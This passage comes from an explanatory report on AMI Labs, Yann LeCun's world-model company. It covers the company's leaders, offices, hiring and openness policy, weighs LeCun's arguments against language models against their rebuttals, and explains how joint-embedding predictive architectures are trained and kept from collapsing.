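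This could cause a conflict of interest, because 224 Ventures invests in robotics and AMI Labs hopes to sell to robot makers. LeCun could end up with a stake in one of his company's customers or rivals, though the small cheques limit the money involved. AMI Labs' investors may be more concerned about his time, since many of them invested because of him.

LeBrun has spent 24 years building AI products, nearly all of them involving language. He studied at two French engineering schools, École Polytechnique and Télécom Paris, and then founded VirtuOz, which made chatbots for large companies. The speech technology company Nuance bought it in 2012. His next company, Wit.ai, made tools that let programmers turn what a user said or typed into a command that software could carry out. Facebook bought it in 2015. According to Aleph's profile of him, LeBrun then spent four years as FAIR's head of engineering.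 He then co-founded Nabla, the medical software company. French Tech Journal reports that 85,000 physicians use its software.

When AMI Labs launched, LeBrun acknowledged in a statement that Capacity reproduced that the products he had shipped "all relied on 'shortcuts'". He meant that they imitated intelligence without understanding the world. He thinks predicting text works well for summaries, code and mathematics, but that a factory or hospital needs something else. Unlike LeCun, LeBrun has sold products to businesses, at three companies, but none of those products controlled a machine.

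### The other four leaders

Laurent Solly, the chief operating officer, is the only one of the six who is neither a scientist nor an engineer. He spent 12 years at Meta and became its vice-president for Europe. Before that he ran the advertising arm of the French television group TF1, and earlier he was chief of staff to Nicolas Sarkozy, before Sarkozy became president of France. Solly has dealt with governments and big companies for most of his career, which is relevant experience for AMI Labs because it has a state bank among its shareholders and wants large European manufacturers as partners.

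Saining Xie, the chief science officer, works in New York, where he is also an assistant professor at New York University. He was previously a researcher at FAIR and Google DeepMind. His best-known work is the diffusion transformer, which he and William Peebles introduced in 2022. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Xie and Peebles showed that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, does this well and improves as it gets bigger. OpenAI later built its video generator, Sora, on the same design. Many other generative video systems also use diffusion transformers, but AMI Labs thinks such systems are the wrong way to model the world.

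Pascale Fung, the chief research and innovation officer, came to world models from language research. She was a senior director at FAIR and is still a chair professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, although she lives in Paris. Since 2019 she has studied hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements, and she co-wrote a widely cited survey of the subject. More recently she worked on VL-JEPA, a version of LeCun's architecture that connects video with language.

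In July 2026, Fung gave an invited talk at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Leiphone published it in Chinese as *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. Much of the talk was about smart glasses. Fung gave the example of a traveller buying a ticket in the Paris metro for the first time. An assistant in the glasses sees the ticket machine from the traveller's point of view, works out what they want to do and explains each step. It also remembers the visit, so it doesn't repeat the lesson. Fung said she had worked on such assistants at Meta and continued to do so at AMI Labs, which explains why the company lists wearable devices among its applications, along with factories and robots.

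Michael Rabbat is vice-president for world models, so he is responsible for the company's central technical task. He directed FAIR's Montreal laboratory and taught at McGill University for more than 11 years. He co-authored I-JEPA (2023), which applied LeCun's architecture to still images, and V-JEPA 2 (2025), which applied it to video and then to controlling a robot arm.

By June 2026, AMI Labs had added a seventh leader, Min Lin, to its home page. Lin heads the Singapore office, worked at Sea from 2018 to 2024, and is known for global average pooling, a technique used in image-recognition networks. These networks produce many grids of numbers, each recording where in the picture a particular feature appears. Older networks fed all these numbers into a large final layer, which took up much of the network's memory and tended to memorise the training images. Lin's method replaces each grid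 with the average of its numbers. French Tech Journal notes that several landmark networks used it.

### Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore

AMI Labs has offices in four cities on three continents, a lot for such a small company. The table below sorts the 27 people on French Tech Journal's unofficial June 2026 roster by city. "Research" includes research engineers and the leaders who are scientists.

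| Office | People named | In research | In management, engineering and operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| New York | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Singapore | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Montreal | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Paris and New York (LeCun) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

LeBrun, Solly and Fung work at the Paris headquarters, as does Christophe Tcheng, the vice-president for engineering, who came from Meta and had earlier worked at the travel technology company Amadeus. Aurélia Bortone-Bouvet, one of the two chiefs of staff, looks for industrial partners. The roster lists four researchers in Paris, three of them doctoral students. It draws on LinkedIn and public announcements, so it may miss people who haven't made their jobs public. The French government has embraced AMI Labs as a national champion, though most of the company's known senior researchers work in North America.

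The largest group is in New York. The office is there because LeCun and Xie teach at New York University. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) places it in SoHo, a short walk from the university. Li Jing, who also works there, is the head of pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a network learns from a large amount of unlabelled data. It is usually the most expensive stage. Jing came from OpenAI and had earlier worked with LeCun at FAIR on Barlow Twins, a method of learning embeddings from unlabelled images. Bingyi Kang, another New York researcher, helped develop Depth Anything, a series of models that estimate how far away each object in an ordinary photograph is.

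Rabbat leads research in Montreal, where he already lived and worked. He says in Montréal International's *Advanced Machine Intelligence* that the office is there to put the company close to exceptional scientists. Montréal International promotes investment in the city, so it has an interest in publishing such praise, but recent hires support his explanation. Scott Fujimoto, who studies how machines learn by trial and error, spent more than five years at Mila, Montreal's large academic AI institute, and then worked at Meta, according to French Tech Journal's *Scott Fujimoto*. He had joined AMI Labs by August 2026. Mahmoud Assran followed in October as a founding scientist. He is probably the company's most important research hire since its launch, because he was the first author of both I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2.

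The company chose Singapore for its AI researchers and its proximity to possible customers in Asia. The plan for this office is the most detailed that AMI Labs has made public. In March 2026 the company had four staff there, in a shared WeWork building on Robinson Road, and planned to have 20 within a year, according to The Star's *AI ‘godfather’ raises US$1bil for start-up* (2026), which reprinted an interview from The Straits Times. The staff will first do research and help the other offices build computing infrastructure, and will later transfer the technology to industrial partners.

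The June roster still listed only four people in Singapore. One was Brian Li, who had worked on world models at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Another, Xinyi Wan, had been an engineering lead at Sea's AI laboratory, according to French Tech Journal. Sea has also invested in AMI Labs, and one of AMI Labs' office heads came from Sea. To reach 20 people by March 2027, the Singapore office would have to hire much faster than it seems to have hired in its first few months.

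### How fast the company is hiring

The Decoder counted about a dozen employees at the launch. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, put the number at roughly 10 and reported a target of 30 to 50 within six months, or by September.

The 27 names on the June roster are a minimum. The roster omits Chloe Giraut-Pierron, who has worked for AMI Labs since November 2025, before the founders registered it, and is now vice-president for finance. When David Fan joined the New York office from FAIR, he named her among the people he was excited to work with, in a post that French Tech Journal quoted. Adding her, Fujimoto and Assran brings the total to 30 by mid-October, if nobody left. AMI Labs has therefore probably reached at least the lower end of its target.

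FutureSearch (2026), which makes forecasts about AI companies, found in August that only two or three people at AMI Labs had held senior technical posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The clear cases were Li Jing and Sanghyun Woo, who had been a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. FutureSearch expected the number to reach six or seven by August 2027, with most of the new ones coming from DeepMind, which has many researchers in Paris and London.

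FutureSearch gives several reasons for the low number. European laboratories are competing for the same people, some of whom have contracts with garden leave, a period in which a departing employee is paid but may not start work elsewhere. A company that considers language models a dead end also appeals less to people who have built their careers on them. The count excludes everyone from Meta, though, and LeCun's old laboratory there was the best place to find people who knew how to build a JEPA. Fan and Matthew Muckley, who both work in New York, co-wrote the V-JEPA 2 paper with Assran and Rabbat. The low number reflects AMI Labs' unusual approach more than the quality of its staff. The company may find it harder to replace experience of very large training runs, which is more common at OpenAI and Google than in academic research.

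### Publishing papers and code

AMI Labs has promised to work with academic researchers through open publications and open-source software, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep most details of their best models secret. LeCun told The Straits Times that "a big chunk of the research activity will be open" and that the company would release models as well as papers to create a community. In March, LeBrun similarly told TechCrunch that things move faster when they are open, and that it was in the company's own interest to have other researchers working around it.

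The argument for openness is stronger for AMI Labs than for OpenAI. Thousands of researchers already improve language models, while LeCun admits, according to The Star, that world models have yet to catch on with industry. If university groups adopt JEPA, they will find some of its faults and train people whom AMI Labs can hire. Openness also suits the staff, because LeCun, Xie and Fung are professors, and doctoral students need research they can publish for their theses.

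In its first months, the company had little of its own to release. Leiphone credits Fung and LeCun's team with V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 and VL-JEPA, but that work began at Meta. The clearest example of AMI Labs keeping its promise came on 5 October 2026, with the release of *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning over long periods, and its code. All five researchers list Advanced Machine Intelligence as an affiliation, though four also list a university or the French research institute Inria. The lead author, Wancong Zhang, is LeCun's doctoral student and became an intern at the company in May. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) points out that most earlier papers by AMI Labs' staff had ties to previous employers.

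The same article mistakenly counts RoboJEPA, another release of that week, as AMI Labs' work. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta and research institutions in Montreal as affiliations, and Meta hosts the code. The confusion probably arose because Assran, one of the senior authors, had just moved to AMI Labs. Meta's release was also the larger of the two. It included the trained models, the largest with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while the image encoder in H-JEPA has only a few million. LeCun's former laboratory is still developing his architecture and releasing the results for free.

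AMI Labs gave up little revenue by releasing H-JEPA, because nobody would pay for a small research model tested mainly in simulation. The policy of openness will be harder to keep once the company has a model that a manufacturer wants to buy. LeCun promised openness for a big part of the research, not all of it, and Built In reports that Nabla has preferential access to the company's future technology. AMI Labs can't offer one customer early access to a model it publishes immediately, so it will have to hold some work back, at least for a while.

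## Why LeCun thinks language models are not enough, and the replies

AMI Labs' research rests on LeCun's view that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports a talk in which he said that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on language models reaching that level, and called the idea that they will "complete BS". He accepts that language models are useful. He doesn't expect anyone else to succeed quickly either, and thinks that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they are on a good path.

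LeCun has four main arguments, each independent of the others. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended language models in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered. Brown compared next-word prediction to evolution, in which a rule as simple as having more offspring led to great complexity. He saw no sign that adding data and computing power had stopped helping.

### How much a four-year-old has seen

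A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, the child has received

57.6 million seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

That is about the size of the text a large language model trains on, which would take a person around half a million years to read. LeCun concludes that most human knowledge comes from observing and physically interacting with the world, and that text alone cannot replace that experience.

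His figures have changed. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second and that a child takes in 10^15 bytes in total, 50 times the 2 × 10^13 bytes of training text. Since then the training text has grown about fivefold and his estimate of the child's visual data has fallen tenfold, so the two are now equal. The blog post *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him using 1 megabyte a second. The Decoder's report mistakenly combines the old rate of 20 megabytes a second with the new total of 10^14 bytes, though that rate would give 10^15.

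The lower rates fit the physiology better. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews an estimate based on recordings from guinea pig retinas. Scaled to the roughly one million nerve fibres that leave a human retina, the estimate is about 10^7 bits a second per eye, or 2.5 megabytes a second for both eyes.

However, the brain discards much of the visual signal during processing. *The restless brain*, a review of spontaneous brain activity, gives much lower data rates for the later stages, and its estimate for the optic nerve is a tenth of the one above. The table converts each rate into a total for 16,000 hours.

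| Where one measures | Bits per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Light arriving at the retina | 10^10 | 7 × 10^16 bytes |
| Leaving both retinas, estimate from guinea pigs | 2 × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^14 bytes |
| Leaving the retina, lower estimate | 10^6 | 7 × 10^12 bytes |
| Reaching the input layer of the visual cortex | 10^4 | 7 × 10^10 bytes |
| All human behaviour, as Xie and Alanwar report it | 10 | 7 × 10^7 bytes |

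LeCun finds that a child and a language model have received about the same amount of data only because he measures the child's data at the optic nerve. If he measured it at the visual cortex, the child would have received less than a thousandth as much as the model.

The number of raw bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. At LeCun's rate, a child who stares at a white wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, thousands of times as much data as the text of a physics textbook. Fridman made a similar objection, that language is already compressed. LeCun agreed but argued that repetition helps, because a network that learns by prediction needs regularities to find, and video has far more of them than text. This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't rely on comparing total bytes. The question becomes whether text leaves out something a machine needs to know.

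Fridman suspected that text leaves out little. He suggested that people make so many jokes about knocked-over cups that a model could work out gravity from them. LeCun answered that most of what babies learn does not appear in any text, because nobody needs to say it.

People born blind offer some evidence that words carry much of what the eyes see. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites research in which blind and sighted adults judged the similarity of visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically. According to Xie and Alanwar, people born blind also learn from language what animals look like, and differ from sighted people mainly on colour. But a blind child also bumps into tables, holds cups and hears them break. One old estimate puts the data rate of touch at a tenth that of vision, which is still a lot of experience that a chatbot never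 has.

Researchers have also trained networks on video filmed from young children's point of view. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes one model trained on 868 hours of this video, about 5% of LeCun's 16,000, and another trained on only 132 hours from one child. The paper supports LeCun's belief that a machine can learn a lot from a child's visual experience. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) used 472 hours of similar video to train V-JEPA, a version of LeCun's architecture, and is more doubtful. A network trained on recordings cannot choose what to look at or pick up, as children do.

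LeCun is right that text omits an enormous source of experience. His byte count does not show how much of that experience intelligence requires.

### Errors that multiply

LeCun argues that any token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes may take the answer outside the set of correct answers. If every token does so with the same probability e, independently of the others, and the model never recovers, then

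P(an answer of n tokens is right) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of e = 0.01 per token and an answer of n = 500 tokens, less than a page of English, the probability that the whole answer is correct is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Better training makes e smaller, but the probability still falls towards zero as the answer gets longer. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) expresses this as a half-life of about 0.69/e tokens, which is roughly 70 tokens when e is 1% and 700 when e is 0.1%.

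Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them. LeCun himself told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption".

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that every token has the same error rate. It cites measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens matter much to the rest of a text. An error in a name or a "not" can ruin an answer, but most other words are easy to predict from the words around them. If 45 of the 500 tokens are decisive, each of those has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the others never spoil the answer, the chance of a right answer is 0.99^45, or 64%.

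This helps less than it seems to, because the example also cuts the average error rate to 0.09%. If the average stays at 1%, each decisive token must be wrong 11% of the time, and the chance of a right answer is again below 1%. Arbuzov and colleagues' argument works only if the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text. They think it does, but they describe their theory as a synthesis of other people's results and have not fitted it to data.

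Errors are not independent either, though at first this makes things worse for language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a very easy task. Each model received a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers. At every turn it got a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the accuracy of even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models had the same problem.

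Reasoning models did not. They write out intermediate working before they answer, and can go back over it. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer at once, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, that would imply about one mistake in 3,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues also point out that, under LeCun's formula, a small gain in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the task that a model can finish half the time ten times as long.

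Language models correct only some of their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes a comparison in which the weakest model, GPT-3.5, corrected 26.8% of its errors and the strongest only 16.7%. One explanation is that a strong model makes fewer but deeper mistakes, which are harder for it to notice. The strongest model still finished with far fewer wrong answers, going from 6% to 5% while GPT-3.5 went from 34% to 25%.

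An outside checker helps more. Suppose a program splits the 500-token answer into ten parts of 50 tokens and can tell whether each part is right. At an error rate of 1% per token, the model gets a part right 61% of the time. If it can try each part up to five times, it gets the whole answer right about 91% of the time, but writes about two thirds more tokens. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. It derives exponential decay for one long chain of reasoning under idealised assumptions, and finds that breaking the chain into segments with resets suppresses the decay.

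LeCun's formula therefore describes a model that writes a long answer without ever checking what it has written. It gives a good reason to add checks, but it doesn't set a limit on what a language model can do with them.

### Words come from a list and video frames do not

A language model predicts each token from perhaps 100,000 options, while a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10^9864 possible versions. This is why LeCun thinks the method behind language models won't work for data from cameras and other sensors.

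The number of possibilities can't be the whole problem. A 500-token answer has about 10^2500 possible versions, and a language model generates one by choosing one token at a time. Engineers can do something similar with video by cutting each frame into small squares and turning each square into a token. LeCun says people have tried this and it doesn't work very well (LeCun and Manyika).

His reason is that many details of the future can't be predicted from the past. When a camera pans around a room, a good model might predict that a wall and a lamp will come into view, but it can't predict what the painting on the wall looks like or how the carpet is woven. If it has to give one best guess for every pixel, it averages the possible carpets and produces a blur. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues at FAIR had spent about ten years trying to make networks learn from video by predicting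 pixels, and that the networks never learned good representations. His own architecture predicts embeddings instead, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the carpet's weave.

The best reply to LeCun is that diffusion models already generate convincing video. A diffusion model removes noise until one plausible frame is left. In effect, it draws a sample from the probability distribution that LeCun says nobody can write down, without having to list the possible frames. This disproves the strongest version of his argument, that generative methods can't handle continuous data at all. It doesn't show whether a model that can generate a realistic carpet has learned anything a robot needs.

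Research on systems that combine pictures with language gives LeCun better support. He told Fridman that vision-language models, which turn an image into something like tokens and pass it to a language model, use language as a crutch for poor vision. Xie and Alanwar review studies in which such models fail simple visual questions and often answer without using the image. They also tested six models on pictures paired with conflicting text. An ideal observer would trust each source according to its reliability. The models shifted in the right direction, but only by 11% to 82% of the ideal amount, and many simply copied the text.

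Xie and Alanwar conclude that a system should use language to communicate with people, not in its internal workings. They point out that visual representations learned without language now match those learned with it. Their conclusion is close to LeCun's position, though this evidence doesn't show that his architecture is the best way to learn such representations.

### Acting without predicting the result

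LeCun argues that a pure language model doesn't search among possible outcomes before it writes. Someone carrying a full tray towards a door can do this by imagining the tray tipping, and then put it down first. LeCun told Fridman that a language model's reasoning is primitive because it spends the same amount of computation on each token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible.

At Brown University, he applied the argument to agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending an email or changing a file. The university quotes him as saying that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their actions. He called this a very bad way to choose an action.

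A language model can use more computation on a problem by writing more tokens, even if the computation per token is constant. A reasoning model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning uses roughly a hundred times as much computation as one that writes 500. It can also predict in words that, for example, deleting a file will break a program, and then change its plan. Other systems generate many candidate answers, score them and keep the best.

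LeCun accepts that this last method is a form of search, though a very primitive one, and says that such systems are no longer pure LLMs. This protects his claim but makes it less interesting, since the companies he criticises now sell reasoning models and agents. In the 2024 interview he also predicted that systems able to plan their answers would have a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs, which write one token after another. DeepSeek-R1, released less than a year later, was still autoregressive.

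LeCun's more specific claim, still unresolved, is that the search should take place among abstract representations, not among sentences. Xie and Alanwar give some evidence for this. People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and algebra. Models that reason with embeddings or images also beat models that reason in words on several tasks.

LeCun's argument is also stronger for factories and hospitals than for office work, because physical mistakes are harder to undo. A software agent can run a program, read the error message and try again, so it can manage without predicting much. A robot can't undo dropping a glass, so it has more need to predict what will happen before it acts.

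### Proofs and paid work in 2026

The 2026 results in mathematics are a severe test of LeCun's position. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so an efficient method for doing so probably doesn't exist. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory.

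LeCun told Fridman that language models faced with a new situation would have to "regurgitate" plans they had already seen, and that fine-tuning them on more and more questions produces something like a giant lookup table. The proof is strong evidence against both claims, because a model can't copy the solution to an open problem from its training text. It also weakens the argument from compounding errors, because a single false step can invalidate a long proof.

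LeCun can reply that mathematics suits language models unusually well. He noted in LeCun and Manyika that a computer can run programs and check proofs, so a system can rate its own attempts, while in most other fields a person has to judge them. OpenAI's proof came with a version for Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Mathematics also consists of symbols, so it has none of the noise that he says language models can't handle.

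This reply is weaker for the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Most such work has no checker like Lean. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

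If a typical project takes 100,000 tokens, a 41.3% success rate would require fewer than one fatal, unrepaired error per 100,000 tokens under LeCun's formula. Either the agents make extremely few errors or they repair them, and in both cases compounding is a poor reason to expect language models to stall.

The index is also evidence against the claim that language models can't plan, at least for work on a computer. But the agent failed on nearly 59% of the projects, so it was far from matching a professional on every project. The projects were all remote work delivered as files, so the index didn't test physical tasks.

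### Cars, domestic robots and cats

In Paris in July 2026, according to Dina's account, LeCun accepted that language models handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams, but said they would not lead to real intelligence. He pointed to cars, domestic robots and cats, examples he had explained more fully in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a 10-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go. Cats have no language, yet he thinks they understand the physical world much better than any LLM and can plan complex actions.

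The car example is about how fast a machine learns. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, but they needed far more than 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. The teenager, though, starts with 17 years of experience with moving objects. LeCun would agree, since he thinks language models lack this experience. The proofs are not evidence either way.

Domestic robots are a more direct test, because many developers now build them on language models. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces movements for a robot. Its core is usually a language model already trained on text and pictures, which is then trained on recordings of robots so that it can act. Developers hope the language model will supply general knowledge, such as what a sink is, before the robot has ever used one. In 2025 the American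 company Physical Intelligence showed one such model, π0.5, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That is more than one would expect from LeCun's remarks about language models.

Xie and Alanwar found that such robots can learn to rely on the objects they see and ignore their instructions. They trained one type of model on scenes in which only the instruction identified the task, and it followed the instruction in 97% of trials. When they trained the same type on scenes whose layout already showed which task to do, and then changed the instruction, it followed the new instruction in 0% of trials. On the same test, π0.5 followed the new instruction in 28% of trials and completed neither task in 42%.

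The experiment fits LeCun's complaint that these systems can appear competent without understanding what they are doing. But the training data was partly to blame, because the robot could learn the tasks without using the instructions, and the difference between the two models suggests that the training method also matters. A JEPA trained on the same scenes might learn the same shortcut.

Most vision-language-action models also go straight from camera images to a movement without predicting its effects, so LeCun's argument about planning applies to them more directly than to reasoning models. If they still learn to do housework reliably in unfamiliar homes, he will have been wrong about robots too.

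## How a joint-embedding predictive architecture learns

LeCun's alternative to predicting words or pixels is to train an encoder network and a predictor network together on recordings of the world. The recordings need no labels and can be ordinary video or a robot's camera footage with a log of its movements. However, the two networks can reach a perfect score without learning anything, and researchers have tried several ways to prevent this.

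### One training step

Suppose the recording shows a ball rolling across a yard. In an action-conditioned model, a training step goes as follows.

1. The encoder E turns the present frame, o(t), into an embedding. Say it has only two numbers, which happen to stand for the ball's position and speed: (2.0, 1.0).
2. The predictor P takes this embedding and the action a(t), such as a push from a robot's hand or no push at all. It outputs an estimate of the next embedding, say (3.0, 1.0).
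3. The same encoder turns the frame that the camera recorded next, o(t+1), into an embedding. The ball has slowed down on the gravel, so the result is (2.9, 0.8).
4. The training program calculates the squared distance between the two embeddings, 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and adjusts both networks slightly to reduce it.

Over millions of such steps, the program minimises

loss = average of ‖P(E(o(t)), a(t)) − E(o(t+1))‖² + λ R(E)

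The double bars with the small 2 stand for the squared distance in step 4. The expected value is the average over all the recorded moments. R(E) is a penalty that grows when the encoder's embeddings become too alike, and engineers choose the number λ (lambda) to set how much the penalty counts. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) use this loss for a simulated robot that rearranges blocks. Each of its actions is a complete skill, such as stacking a block, while in most other systems an action is a small movement.

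LeWorldModel, which LeCun designed with other academic researchers, is a small example of the same structure. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with about 5 million parameters and a predictor with about 10 million. The model trains on frames and actions, with no rewards or tasks. Each embedding has 192 numbers, none of them labeled with a term such as "speed".

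### Leaves behind a rolling ball

Now suppose the wind is blowing leaves behind the ball. A model that predicts pixels has to account for every leaf, because the next frame is fixed and contains them all. In a JEPA, the target is an embedding that the encoder produces, so training can change the target as well as the prediction.

A JEPA learns to leave out unpredictable detail because encoding it raises the loss. Suppose the embedding has a third number for the position of one leaf, which jumps at random to +1 or −1 in each frame. The best possible prediction is 0, which is wrong by 1 every time and raises the loss from 0.05 to 1.05. If the encoder stops recording the leaf, the loss falls back to 0.05, even though the model is no better at predicting the leaf's position.

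Discarding unpredictable details can lose information that matters. A warning lamp on a machine may flash for a single frame without any visible cause, and the loss function does not distinguish it from the leaf. But if the machine stops whenever the lamp flashes, an encoder that ignores the lamp makes the machine's next state harder to predict, so training favours keeping the lamp in the representation. This works only if the training recordings include such stops and the stops follow soon enough for the model to connect the two events.

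Research on driving gives some evidence that a very compact embedding can lose too much information. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found LeWorldModel fast but too inaccurate for planning a car's path. Slower models that keep a separate embedding for each image patch did better, but they also started from a large image encoder that other researchers had already trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of embedding size.

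A related problem is that the predictor outputs only one embedding. If the ball is about to hit a stone and could bounce left or right, the best single answer may lie between the two, where the ball will never be. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) proposes giving the predictor an extra random input, so that different values of that input can produce different predictions. I-JEPA, the version for still images, is the special case in which the randomness shrinks to zero.

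### How training collapses

The encoder can lower the loss by leaving out the ball as well as the leaves. If it outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every frame, the predictor can output the same values, and the squared distance is 0. This is lower than the useful encoder's 0.05, but the embedding no longer distinguishes a rolling ball from an empty yard.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) calls this complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the embeddings still differ but vary along only a few of the available directions, as when all 192 numbers are copies of the ball's position. Shrinking the embeddings also lowers the loss. If both networks divide their outputs by 10, the error falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, so a falling prediction error alone is not evidence of learning.

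Networks that reconstruct their input avoid complete collapse, because they couldn't rebuild different photographs from a representation that is the same for every input. A JEPA doesn't reconstruct its input, which lets it ignore details such as individual leaves, but it then needs another way to prevent collapse.

### A slowly updated copy of the encoder

I-JEPA and its video successor V-JEPA each use a main encoder and a copy of it. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026), a tutorial that builds I-JEPA from scratch, explains that the model receives a photograph with some regions hidden and predicts the embeddings of those regions from the visible parts. The main encoder processes the visible parts, and the copy produces the target embeddings.

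At each step, the program moves the copy's parameters a small part of the way towards the main encoder's, for example 0.4%. It never adjusts the copy to make the prediction easier. Engineers call this blocking the gradient, which is the signal that indicates how to change each parameter. The main encoder therefore has to match a target that it can't immediately change.

Collapse is still possible. If both copies output the same constant, the error is zero and neither changes again. The method makes training less likely to collapse, but nobody fully understands why. Maes and colleagues point out that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity. It also needs a carefully tuned update schedule and memory for a second encoder. According to Balestriero and LeCun, the training loss in recent JEPAs of this kind is a poor indicator of embedding quality and may not even fall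 steadily.

According to Mo and Tong's *Connecting Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture with Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, one of I-JEPA's two main limitations is that the slow copy fails to prevent complete collapse. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained small action-conditioned JEPAs to steer a dot through mazes whose layouts were not in the training data. Models trained with the slow copy succeeded in 4% of 80 attempts, against 54% for models trained with penalties on variance and covariance. In a simpler room with one wall and a door, the slow-copy models succeeded 43% of the time and the others 89% when the dot took large steps, and 46% and 55% when it took small ones. The encoders had only 2.2 million parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger networks such as I-JEPA and V-JEPA, which used the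 slow copy successfully.

### Penalties on variance and covariance

VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun introduced in 2021, builds the protection into the penalty R(E). The program measures how the embeddings vary across a batch, a group of examples that it processes together.

The variance penalty applies when a number in the embedding varies too little across the batch. An encoder that gives every input the same embedding has no variance, so it incurs the full penalty. The covariance penalty discourages numbers that rise and fall together. Without it, the encoder could avoid the variance penalty by copying the ball's position into all 192 numbers, and the embedding would contain no other information.

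Calculating covariance takes a lot of computation because it involves every pair of numbers in an embedding. An embedding with 192 numbers has about 18,000 pairs, and one with 2,048 has about 2.1 million. Engineers also have to balance the penalties. According to Maes and colleagues, PLDM, an earlier world model based on VICReg, has a loss with seven terms and six settings to tune, while LeWorldModel has one setting.

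VICReg can also fail to penalize a badly shaped set of embeddings. For example, each embedding might have two numbers, where the second equals either the first or its negative, at random. Both numbers have the right spread and their covariance is zero, so neither penalty applies. Yet every embedding lies on one of two crossing lines, leaving the rest of the plane empty. Balestriero and LeCun use this X shape as a test case, and say that researchers have observed shortcut solutions in VICReg.

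### SIGReg and the round Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun's method, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), compares the whole shape of the cloud of embeddings with a Gaussian, or bell curve, that has the same spread in every direction. In two dimensions, this target is a round cloud, densest in the middle. A stretched cloud makes some questions easy to answer and others hard. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, for several standard ways of using embeddings, the Gaussian shape gives the lowest worst-case error when nobody knows in advance what the embeddings will be used for.

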